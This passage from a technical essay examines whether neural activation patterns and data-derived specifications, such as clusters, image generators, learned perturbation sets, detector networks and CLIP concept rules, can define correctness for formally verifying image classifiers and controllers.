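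We can still call a GELU neuron active when z is positive and inactive otherwise, and the inputs that follow such a pattern still form a definite region. But fixing a neuron's state no longer makes it linear. An inactive ReLU neuron always outputs zero, while an inactive GELU neuron can output anything between about −0.17 and 0. If 1,000 inactive GELU neurons feed into a neuron in the next layer, each with a weight of 0.1, the range a verifier must allow for their weighted sum could be as wide as 17.

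Splitting the range of z into smaller intervals reduces this uncertainty but never eliminates it. A verifier may still find a proof if the correct label's score is far enough above the others. However, fixing every neuron's state no longer guarantees that the verifier can prove or disprove the property.

Transformers would have this problem even with ReLU neurons. Their attention layers multiply values computed from the input by weights that also depend on the input, so fixing every neuron's state does not make the network linear.

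Geng and colleagues note that their method can use other sets of neuron states, and suggest dividing a ReLU neuron's positive values into several ranges. Such ranges would also suit smooth activation functions, but someone would have to choose the boundaries, because GELU, for example, has no natural boundary comparable to zero for ReLU, where the formula changes.

### The limits of current verifiers

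Even with ReLU neurons, proofs about class patterns have not gone far beyond small networks. The largest network with such proofs is the CIFAR-10 network, which has 2,568 neurons, and its proofs hold only inside balls.

A pattern helps a verifier by fixing neurons, but the patterns mined for VGG-19 fix too few. They leave between 6,214 and 7,501 neurons free in the fully connected layers alone, compared with at most 312 on MNIST, and they fix none in the convolutional layers. Finer patterns would help the verifier, but the current ones already exclude most test images.

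Splitting the proof at a layer, as Gopinath and colleagues did for ACAS Xu, might help. A verifier could ignore VGG-19's convolutional layers and try to prove that every combination of later neuron values fitting the pattern leads to the right label. But it would then have to consider many combinations that no image can produce, and one of those might be a counterexample.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to study the inside of a network, but they do not use activation patterns. They look for circuits, which are smaller parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a region.

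Their basic method removes one component at a time, much as Coarsen frees neurons. But testing single components is not enough to find a minimal circuit. Suppose a network outputs x₂, and a circuit adds x₂, x₁ and x₁ in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Removing any one term changes the result, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Activation patterns avoid this problem because their verification is monotone.

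Hadad and colleagues tested their method on vision networks that are standard in verification research. Their guarantees about inputs cover only norm balls around chosen examples, not new images outside them.

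## Do training data, or patterns mined from them, say what is correct?

Even if a verifier could handle any network, and the verified regions contained every test image, we would still need to know whether the labels it proves are correct. Labelled examples give some information about correct answers because people supplied the labels, but they cover only finitely many points, and some of the labels are wrong. An activation pattern covers a whole region, but the shape of that region depends on the network under test. A verifier can therefore prove that the network gives the same label throughout the region even when that label is wrong for much of it.

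### Many networks fit the same examples

The three-neuron network labels an input A roughly when x₁ is greater than x₂. Suppose the true rule is that an input is A when x₁ is at least 0.5. The network and the true rule agree on both training points labelled A, (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2), on the test point (0.9, 0.2), and on (0.2, 0.7), which is B. Nobody could tell from these four examples that the network wrongly labels (0.3, 0.1) A and (0.6, 0.9) B.

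D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 per day. Yet in the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%.

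D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real medical data. Using the UK Biobank, a large health database, they predicted the pressure inside people's eyes from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor needs only one variant from each cluster. They built 1,000 predictors that used different variants from these clusters. All were about equally accurate on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British".

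The rank correlation between the predictors' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the predictors rank in the same order on both. Choosing the best predictor on the British data would therefore do very little to identify which one works best on the other group. The usual method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the "non-British" data.

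These predictors are simple linear models, but D'Amour and colleagues report similar results for neural networks that process images, text and medical records. In some of those experiments, the networks differed only in the random seed used for training.

Norm balls narrow the choice a little, because they specify the label at more points than the examples do. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, since robustness concerns inputs outside the dataset. Somebody has to assume that the correct label stays the same near each example, and choose the radius within which it does. In the example, a ball of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.3) contains only points whose correct label is A. The largest ball that a verifier can prove robust, with a radius just under 0.175, also contains (0.45, 0.3), whose correct label is B. The choice of radius therefore adds information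 that is in neither the examples nor the network, and a poor choice makes the specification wrong.

### When the labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated how many labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets. For each set, a program flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful, and people then checked all or a sample of them. An estimated 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The estimate was 0.15% for MNIST (15 of its 10,000 test images), 0.54% for CIFAR-10, and nearly 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These figures are minimums because the program may have missed some errors.

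If an image is mislabelled, requiring a network to output the given label throughout a ball around that image is a wrong specification. If the dataset labels a clear 7 as a 1, a verifier will report a counterexample for a network that correctly classifies the image as a 7, and a proof for one that outputs 1 throughout the ball. Defining robustness by the network's own prediction avoids this, but only because that definition doesn't use the label.

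Scattered label errors do less harm to a class pattern, because mining combines thousands of examples. With δ = 1, a single mislabelled image can free a neuron on which all the other images agree. With δ = 0.99 and 6,000 images in the class, up to 60 images can disagree before the neuron becomes free. In the follow-up paper, Geng and colleagues give noisy data as one reason for including δ. A δ below 1 protects the pattern against occasional mistakes, but not against an error that affects most of a class.

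### Held-out accuracy as a requirement

Data can also serve as a requirement without balls around individual inputs. We can require a network to correctly classify at least 98% of images from the same source as the test set. This requirement covers unseen images, needs no definition of a "7", and uses labels that do not come from the network. D'Amour and colleagues describe a successful held-out test as a contract about average performance on future data of the same kind.

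The size of the test set limits how strict such a contract can be. If a network's error rate were p, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 300 correct answers in a row rule out an error rate above 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million correct answers in a row. The labels would also have to be accurate enough, since wrong labels in MNIST would make a perfect network appear to make 15 mistakes.

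Held-out accuracy is a good requirement for someone who cares about average performance on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't determine how a model behaves on other inputs. All 1,000 eye-pressure predictors met essentially the same accuracy requirement on British participants.

Aviation regulators place requirements on the dataset. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. The guidance also covers the accuracy of labels and the independence of test data from training data. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on a joint standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, for developing aircraft products that contain machine learning.

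Under this approach, people state what the data must contain before using it to judge a network. For a system that finds runways in camera images, they might require enough pictures taken at night, in rain and at each kind of airport. An inspector can then point out that images of snowy runways are missing, which nobody could conclude from the dataset alone. I think this is the strongest case for treating data as a requirement, though much of its strength comes from the written description of the operating conditions. Even a very good dataset doesn't specify how the network should behave on inputs between its examples.

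### A pattern comes from the network under test

The verified pattern (1, \*, \*) covers every input with x₁ > x₂ and guarantees the label A. Under the true rule, the covered points that should be labeled B are those with x₂ < x₁ < 0.5, such as (0.3, 0.1). They form a triangle with an area of 0.125, a quarter of the pattern's region. The same triangle makes up half the region of the finer pattern (1, 0, 0), which we mined directly from the two training points. A verifier easily proves that both patterns guarantee A because its query doesn't include the true rule.

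The verifier proves that whenever certain neurons of a network are in certain states, the network gives a certain label. Both the condition and the conclusion are about the network. In the follow-up paper, Geng and colleagues write that any data covered by a verified pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class", but their formal property establishes only that the network assigns the data to that class.

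Geng and colleagues make a similar slip in the 2023 paper. They describe an ideal pattern for a class and call it a condition for solving classification problems perfectly. The condition is that, among the examples labeled with that class, the network correctly classifies exactly those that follow the pattern. But a network that misclassifies half of all 7s can meet this condition, as long as the misclassified 7s don't follow the pattern.

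An extreme example shows the circularity. Suppose we define the digit 1 as any image for which the network scores 1 higher than every other digit. The network then labels all such images 1 by definition, so the specification is trivially proved. It also covers every test image of a 1 that the network gets right, which is the most any verified pattern can cover. Yet it doesn't describe what a 1 looks like. A pattern of hidden neurons is more informative because it describes how the network reaches its answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

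Using a ball around a labelled example as a specification is less circular, because the network determines neither the ball's centre nor its shape. If we use the dataset's label, the network can fail the specification at the centre.

In the follow-up, Geng and colleagues describe a "chicken-egg problem" in which a definition is needed but nobody can write it down. They propose learning the specification with a separate algorithm, and regard balls around examples as a badly overfitted version of this idea. Their own algorithm is separate from the one that trains the network, but it works on the trained network's neuron states, so whatever the network has learned wrongly can end up in the specification.

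### Changing the network changes the specification

Swapping the first two neurons of the three-neuron network, together with their connections, does not change its outputs. But the first neuron now computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so (1, \*, \*) describes the inputs with x₂ > x₁. The claim that all of these inputs get the label A is false, since the score at (0, 1) is −1.9. The same pattern therefore passes on the original network and fails on the reordered one, even though both compute the same function.

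We could fix this example by swapping the entries of the pattern too. Retraining is harder to correct for, because a network trained from a new random start may have no neuron that does the same job as the old first neuron, so we would have to mine a new pattern. If each network then passes with its own pattern, we cannot conclude that both meet the same requirement.

Patterns are awkward for comparing products because they refer to the hidden neurons of a particular network. An engineer can check two collision-avoidance networks against Property 3, or two digit classifiers against the same set of balls, because these specifications mention only inputs and outputs. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the standard format for verification queries has no built-in way to refer to hidden neurons. They list this as a shortcoming, but it also means that a specification in the format applies to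 any network with suitable inputs and outputs.

A supporter of patterns could answer that the requirement is the whole procedure, meaning the training set, the mining rule and δ. An engineer could fix these in advance, apply them to each new network, and demand both a proof and a minimum coverage. This would be a usable acceptance test, but the labelled test images would then be the common standard, and each network would still have its own pattern region. Two networks with the same coverage could be proved correct, in this sense, on very different inputs outside the test set.

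When verification fails, Geng and colleagues write, the counterexample may be a "good" image, which makes it a real adversarial example, or a "garbage" image, which can help to refine the pattern. In ordinary verification, a counterexample counts against the program unless someone decides that the requirement was wrong. Here, revising the requirement is a normal part of the method. This is sensible for exploring what a network does, but a person has to judge each counterexample. If we simply made the pattern finer until the proof succeeded, the network could hardly fail verification, and we would notice its faults only as lower coverage.

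### Certifying a shortcut

Some regularities that a network learns hold in the training data but not when the network is used. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink in the photographs. Surgeons had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous, so ink was good evidence of cancer in the training data. A photograph of a new patient whom no doctor had examined would have no ink.

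Suppose we mined a pattern for "cancer" from such a network. If enough of the cancer photographs contain ink, the neurons that respond to ink will be active on most of them, and the mined pattern may require those neurons to be active. A verifier could then prove that every image with this pattern gets the label "cancer", including a photograph of a harmless mole with ink around it. A photograph of an unmarked cancer might not match the pattern, so the guarantee would not cover it. If the test photographs contain ink too, measured coverage will be high despite this gap.

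Balls around the training photographs would not reveal the problem either, because small changes to each pixel do not remove a line of ink. But the balls do not extend the shortcut to pictures unlike those in the dataset, whereas a pattern can extend it to any image that produces the neuron states it specifies.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this case from underspecification. Here, the most accurate predictor on data from the training source has to use the ink as a shortcut, because the surgeons may have known things that the photograph does not show. More photographs from the same clinics would not help. In an underspecified problem, a predictor without the shortcut would do equally well on held-out data, and training may produce either one, depending on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In both cases, a pattern mined after training describes whichever predictor training produced.

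### What the labels contribute

A verified pattern reflects human labels as well as the network's behaviour, because the labels determine which training images go into each class pattern. If a network classified every 7 as a 1, the pattern mined from images labelled 7 would contain inputs that the network classifies as 1, and verification would fail. A proof for the class "7" therefore shows that the network classifies the whole region the way people labelled the examples that follow the pattern. The objection is about the rest of the region, where nobody has labelled anything.

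Coarsening adds more of these unlabelled inputs. When Coarsen frees a neuron, it checks only that the network still gives the same label, not that this label is correct for the new inputs. In the three-neuron example, freeing two neurons reduced the share of the region with a wrong label from a half to a quarter, because A happened to be the correct label for the added inputs. But the verifier would still have accepted them if the correct label for all of them had been B.

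All 959 held-out test images that follow the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 have the label 1. By the same calculation as before, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of future images that follow this pattern will also have the label 1, if they come from the same source as the test set. This is useful evidence about correctness, but it comes from counting labels and doesn't require a verifier.

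The proof establishes that the network will output "1" for every image that follows the pattern. The count gives us good reason to think that "1" is the right answer for ordinary handwriting that follows it. Some other images that follow the pattern would probably look like static to a person and have no right answer. A definition of the digit 1 should exclude static, but a proof that the network labels static as "1" counts as a successful verification of the pattern.

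In the preprint of their 2023 paper, Geng and colleagues call the verified pattern a "candidate" machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. In the published version, they call it a "reasonable" one. "Candidate" seems more accurate to me, because somebody still has to check the pattern against real 1s.

### The 7 that follows the pattern for 1

The first figure of the 2023 paper includes a test image that the dataset labels 7. According to the caption, "our verified NAP (for digit 1)", where NAP means neural activation pattern, disagrees with that label. Geng and colleagues use this image to show that data can be imperfect. But the pattern for 1 that they verified over the whole input space is the one for δ = 0.99, and their table of counts lists no test image of another digit that follows that pattern.

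The published version does not explain the conflict, but 28 test images in its appendix offer a clue. Each follows another digit's pattern, and the network misclassifies all of them, including a 7 classified as a 1. Each image is titled "delta=0.0". Charts in the same appendix are titled "delta: 0.0" where the caption gives δ = 1.00, and "delta: 0.01" where it gives δ = 0.99. The plotting program evidently recorded 1 − δ, so these images follow the patterns for δ = 1. The table lists eight images of other digits that follow the pattern for the digit 1 at that setting.

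The 7 in the first figure is probably one of those eight. If so, the pattern for 1 is not verified, contrary to the caption, because Marabou found counterexamples to it at δ = 1. But the counts and the proof may be for different MNIST networks, in which case the verified pattern for 1 might really contain an image labelled 7. Readers could check this if the paper gave the image's number in the test set.

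### Are the labels to blame?

Geng and colleagues argue that for the images in their appendix, it is more reasonable to blame the label than the network. A person can judge this only by looking at each image, and some handwritten digits are ambiguous even then. (The appendix also contains a labelling error: one image is labelled 2 in its title and 3 in its caption.) The 28 images are a selection, which Geng and colleagues describe as "interesting" examples. In total, the ten patterns for δ = 1 have 208 matches with images of another digit.

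Bad labels seem to explain only a minority of these matches at δ = 1. In an independent count, Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 15 wrong labels in the whole MNIST test set. Even if each of those images followed one wrong pattern, they would account for only about 7% of the 208 matches. At δ = 0.99, they could account for up to 15 of the 24 wrong matches, leaving at least nine unexplained. This comparison is rough because the true number of label errors may be higher than 15.

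Geng and colleagues also say that ideally all inputs with the same label should follow the same pattern, and that their mined patterns seem to achieve this once noisy images are excluded. Their own counts do not support this stronger claim. Even at δ = 1, 251 test images do not follow the pattern of their own digit, and at δ = 0.99 the number rises to 2,185. Most of these cannot be label errors unless the independent count of label errors is far too low. They are more likely to be correctly labelled digits in somewhat unusual handwriting.

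Patterns might still help people find wrong labels. If an image labelled 7 follows a verified pattern for 1, the network must classify it as a 1, so comparing the network's answers with the labels would already flag the image. Following the pattern also means that the neurons it fixes are in states typical of a 1, which may make a wrong label more likely than it is for other flagged images. Geng and colleagues do not test this, but people could do so by comparing how often the labels are wrong among flagged images that follow a pattern and among those that follow none.

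## Can data yield a specification in other ways?

The region that an activation pattern defines depends on the network under test, so it can reflect that network's mistakes. Researchers have also built specifications from data by clustering the training points, training a generator of realistic images, training a second network to recognise the relevant inputs, and using a vision-language model to describe images in words. Some of these specifications are independent of the network under test, and some cover new images that norm balls miss. But each relies on another component fitted to data, so the value of a proof depends on how good that component is.

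### Regions grown from clusters

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) draws balls around groups of examples instead of single examples. It finds the groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups so that each point is closest to the centre of its own group. It starts with as many groups as there are labels, then runs k-means again inside any group with more than one label, until every group has a single label. It then draws a ball around each group's centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the group's examples from the centre. It uses the average rather than the largest distance because the edge of a group may lie close to another class. A verifier then checks the densest balls, one wrong label at a time.

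In the three-neuron example, suppose the two training points labelled A form one group. Their centre is (0.65, 0.25), and each point lies 0.1 from it in L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences in each input). The region within that distance of the centre is a diamond with an area of 0.02. The network labels the whole diamond A, which is correct under the true rule that an input is A when x₁ is at least 0.5. The verified pattern (1, \*, \*) covers an area 25 times larger but is wrong on a quarter of it. The diamond stays close to the data, so it avoids this error but also leaves out the test point (0.9, 0.2).

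For one ACAS Xu network, DeepSafe sorted about 2.7 million labelled inputs into 7,100 groups, plus 146 inputs on their own. Reluplex then ran for up to 12 hours on the region for each of the 40 densest groups. It proved 18 regions safe against every wrong label and nine safe against some wrong labels, found counterexamples in six, and ran out of time on three. These outcomes add up to 36, and the paper does not explain the other four. The network's developers asked for a narrower search that kept three of the five input variables at values typical of the group. Counterexamples remained in four regions, and the developers accepted them as real but minor errors.

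DeepSafe's proofs for ACAS Xu cover only a small part of each region. It grouped the inputs by L2 distance, but Reluplex can't handle L2, so DeepSafe checked the L1 ball with the same radius. In five dimensions, that ball has only about 5% of the L2 ball's volume.

On MNIST, DeepSafe produced 4,524 groups with about 13 images each and left 3,029 images ungrouped. None of the ten densest regions was safe. Reluplex found counterexamples for every wrong label in eight of them, and for all but one wrong label in the other two.

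These regions depend only on the data, so an engineer can use the same ones to test any network for the task, but has to trust the clustering. Gopinath and colleagues assume that every input in a ball has the same true label, and they consider the clusters reliable only close to known inputs. They also point out that if the training data are unrepresentative, the cluster and the network may assign the same wrong label to an input.

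They suggested that frequent splitting might mean clustering should use more abstract features than raw inputs. Two years later, Gopinath used features inside the network in Prophecy, which extends the region further from the examples but makes it depend on the network.

### Realistic images from a generator

Norm balls contain mostly noisy copies of known images. A generator, which is a network trained to turn a few numbers into a realistic image, can define a different kind of region. Connecting its output to the input of the network under test creates one network with only a few inputs. A verifier can then check a simple box of those inputs, and the corresponding images vary in the ways the data does.

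Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. They trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two more numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. The joined network therefore has four inputs instead of 128.

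The proof works as follows:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree across.
2. For each cell, compute bounds on the steering angle over all the images that the generator can produce there.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat the last step to follow the aircraft over time.

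Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small area near the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there. The requirement to stay on the runway is a written rule like those for ACAS Xu. It doesn't need to define what a runway looks like in pixels, because the generator supplies that.

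The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. With four inputs, those images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, so almost any real photograph, with its slight noise, lies off that surface. Strict coverage of new images may therefore be zero, as it was for balls around MNIST training images. Katz and colleagues instead measure how far each training image lies from the closest image that the generator can produce, and call the share of training images within a chosen distance "recall". To turn recall into coverage, a verifier would also have to prove the property for every image within that distance of a generated one. They leave combining the generator with noise to future work.

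A poor generator can make the proof easier. One of their generators produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have ignored every view of a dash. They found this fault by measuring recall, and used a better generator. After the first verification runs, they also found that inputs near the edge of the box produced images with odd artefacts. They cut the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the combinations of those inputs, and report that recall barely fell. The correction is reasonable, but it means they adjusted the specification after seeing the results, much as they might make an activation pattern finer after a counterexample.

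Recall on training images also gives no information about conditions missing from the simulator data, which came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Three years later, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described generators of this kind as the state of the art for image-based controllers. It also noted that no established method models the full range of real images.

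### Learned changes to a given image

A generator can also produce altered versions of an existing image. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained one on pairs consisting of a photograph and a corrupted copy, for example with added fog or blur. Their generator g takes the photograph x and a list of numbers z. The region around x is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε}.

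This set is a norm ball in the generator's input space. The images generated from it can include a foggy copy of the photograph, even if the fog changes every pixel by far more than a normal robustness radius.

Wong and Kolter tested whether the region contains real corruptions by searching it for the closest match to each corrupted test image. On CIFAR-10, with 12 kinds of corruption, the average error was only 0.005. This test can detect a region that is too small but not one that is too large, since a region containing every possible image would have zero error. A second measure partly addresses this by checking how close randomly generated images come to the real corruption, and its average error was 0.029.

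They then trained classifiers to resist changes within this region. Under attack at ε = 3.9, their best network kept 66.1% accuracy, against 37.2% for a network trained directly on the corrupted images. (Their text gives 17.8% for the second network, but their table lists that figure under ε = 10.2.)

To get statistical guarantees, they used randomised smoothing, adding the noise to z instead of the pixels. Their best result at ε = 3.9 was certifying 39.4% of test images. They certified none at ε = 10.2.

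The radius determines which corruptions a guarantee includes. About half of the real corruptions correspond to a z of length 3.9 or less, and about three quarters to 10.2 or less. A certificate at radius 3.9 covers most out-of-focus blur and most JPEG compression damage. Most fog, frost and snow corruptions need a z longer than 5, so the certificate does not cover them.

Wong and Kolter improve the shape of the ball, but the region is still local. It contains altered copies of one photograph, not new photographs of the same kind of object, so it does not cover the whole class. Centring it on each new image would lose the human label, as with ordinary balls.

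### A second network inside the specification

Nobody can write down in pixels what a stop sign looks like, but engineers can train a network to detect one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put such a detector inside the specification. If f is the network that drives a car and g is the detector, the requirement is

for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

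The verifier receives the equations of both networks and searches for an image where the detector outputs "yes" but the car does not brake. The specification covers every image that the detector accepts, so it covers whatever share of real stop signs the detector recognises. That share could be very high, and coverage does not depend on how close a new image is to the training data.

If the proof succeeds, the car can fail to brake at a stop sign only when the detector g misses that sign, so the driving network f misses no more signs than g does. Suppose g recognises all 3,000 stop signs in a test. By the calculation used earlier for test sets, we can be 95% confident that g misses at most about 0.1% of signs from the same source. The same limit then applies to every driving network that passes verification against g. Engineers could test f directly on those 3,000 signs, but a trusted detector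 would save them from repeating the test for each new network.

The detector can also mistake a red advertisement for a stop sign, in which case the specification requires the car to brake there. And if f and g both miss signs covered in snow, the proof succeeds even though the car doesn't stop. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the detector on different data and preferably giving it a different design. They suggest that regulators could provide standard detectors.

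Their experiments simplified this requirement so that the classifier must give the matching label whenever a detector recognises a certain digit or traffic sign. They extended Marabou to support multiple networks and tested ten classes from each of two datasets, with five sets of networks per class. On MNIST, where the classifier and the detector each had 30 hidden neurons, Marabou found a counterexample in every case but one, which timed out. On traffic signs reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, with 36 hidden neurons in the classifier and 15 in the detector, it proved the property in every case.

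The traffic-sign result is surprising because the proofs cover every possible image, so two separately trained networks would have to agree even on static. Xie and colleagues attribute the success to the low resolution and do not report the detectors' accuracy. Another possible explanation is that some detectors never output "yes", which would make the property hold trivially. Running each detector on a few real signs would show whether this is the case.

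Static is also a problem when verification fails, because a disagreement about static matters little to a driver. Xie and colleagues try to filter out such inputs with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs familiar images better than strange ones, so the specification can exclude any image with a large reconstruction error. On MNIST, the counterexamples were mostly random noise without this condition, while the two they show with it look much more like digits.

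The formula they checked with the autoencoder is weaker than its verbal description. The description requires the network to classify realistic images correctly and with high confidence, but the formula requires only high confidence in whichever class the network outputs for such an image. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a network that confidently classifies every 7 as a 1 could satisfy it.

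Specifications that involve two networks also need tools that support them. Cordeiro and colleagues noted in 2025 that the standard query format can refer to only one network at a time, but the newer platform CAISAR can handle several. Cordeiro and colleagues also list the specification language of Xie and colleagues as having no implementation, although the 2022 paper that introduced it describes a working prototype and links to its code.

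### Specifications in words

People often know facts about a class even when they cannot define it, such as that a truck has wheels and no ears. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) turn such facts into specifications using CLIP, the model mentioned earlier that matches pictures with captions. One of their rules is that if the classifier predicts "truck", the image must show wheels more strongly than ears.

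CLIP converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image's embedding points in a similar direction to the embedding of a caption that fits it. To represent "wheels", Mangal and colleagues average the embeddings of several captions that mention wheels. They measure the strength of the concept in an image as the cosine of the angle between this average and the image's embedding.

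The classifier's early layers compute its own embeddings, and a final part, the head, turns them into a label. Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map, plus a constant, from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's by minimising the average squared error on a set of images. They can then measure "wheels" and "ears" from the classifier's embedding without running CLIP's image network. They applied this to a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on ten classes of photographs.

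The check is simple because it starts at the embedding z. Let a = Mz + d be the mapped embedding, and let w and e be the directions for wheels and ears, each scaled to length 1. Wheels are stronger than ears when

(w − e) · (Mz + d) > 0.

The length of the vector a cancels out, so this is a linear condition on z. If the head is a single linear layer, the condition for predicting "truck" is linear too. Linear programming can then search a box of embeddings for a violation, regardless of how many neurons the earlier layers have.

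For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, the strengths of wheels and ears, and the head predicts "truck" whenever wheels − ears + 0.2 is positive. At (0.3, 0.4), the head predicts "truck" although ears are stronger, so the rule fails. The failure matters only if some real image has that embedding, which the check cannot determine because it ignores the early layers.

Ignoring the early layers also hides the most serious errors. Suppose they give a picture of a dog an embedding typical of a truck. The head predicts "truck", and the mapped embedding shows wheels and no ears, so the rule holds even though the picture shows ears. We could catch this mistake by measuring the concepts with CLIP's own image network, but then the verifier would have to handle both complete networks. Mangal and colleagues avoid that version because it would not scale.

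The rules themselves can contain mistakes. Under another example rule, an image with metal and wheels but no ears must be a car or a truck. By the basic definition, an image "has" a concept only if that concept is stronger than every other concept on the list. Metal and wheels would each have to be stronger than the other, so no image could meet the rule's condition, and every classifier would satisfy the rule. Mangal and colleagues say that in practice they compare a concept only with irrelevant ones, which avoids the contradiction.

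Even a well-written rule depends on how well CLIP represents the concepts, which captions are chosen and how accurate the map is. CLIP makes mistakes, as the Prophecy trial showed. The map is accurate only on average, so it may be badly wrong for an unusual image.

### What independence costs

The table compares these specifications with class patterns. The last column describes the experiments above rather than the limits of each method.

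| Basis of the specification | New images it covers | Depends on the network under test? | What researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class pattern | 97–99% for three MNIST digits | Yes | The label, on networks with about 1,000 neurons |
| Clusters | Those very close to dense groups of examples | No | 18 of 40 regions on ACAS Xu, none of ten on MNIST |
| Image generator | Close to many, but may contain almost none | No | Safe taxiing with images of 128 pixels |
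| Learned changes | Altered copies of a given image | No | Statistical guarantees for 39% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 3.9 |
| Detector | All those the detector accepts | No | Agreement between networks with about 50 hidden neurons in total |
| Concepts | Those with embeddings in the chosen range | Partly, through the map | Properties of the head, without the early layers |

A detector seems the most promising replacement for a class pattern, because it can cover a whole class and stays the same when the network changes. But the verifier has to analyze the detector as well as the network under test, and a detector good enough to trust on real photographs would be far larger than one with 15 hidden neurons. An image generator also adds neurons for the verifier to analyze. Katz and colleagues' verifier could not use their first generator, so they replaced it with a simpler one that had four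 layers of 256 neurons.

Class patterns and concept rules avoid this work by using values the network under test already computes, but this means neither can reveal when the network has misread an image. Clusters take little work and are independent of the network, but only because they stay close to the examples.

An engineer could combine a pattern with a separately trained detector. The verifier would search for an image that follows the network's pattern for 1 but that the detector rejects as a 1. The pattern would still fix most of the network's neurons, so much of the remaining computation would come from the detector. The search might return a clear 7, which would be an error that pattern verification alone cannot find, or static, which would mean that the pattern is too broad to define a 1. A person would have to look at the image in either case, because the detector, rather than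 the network, might be wrong.
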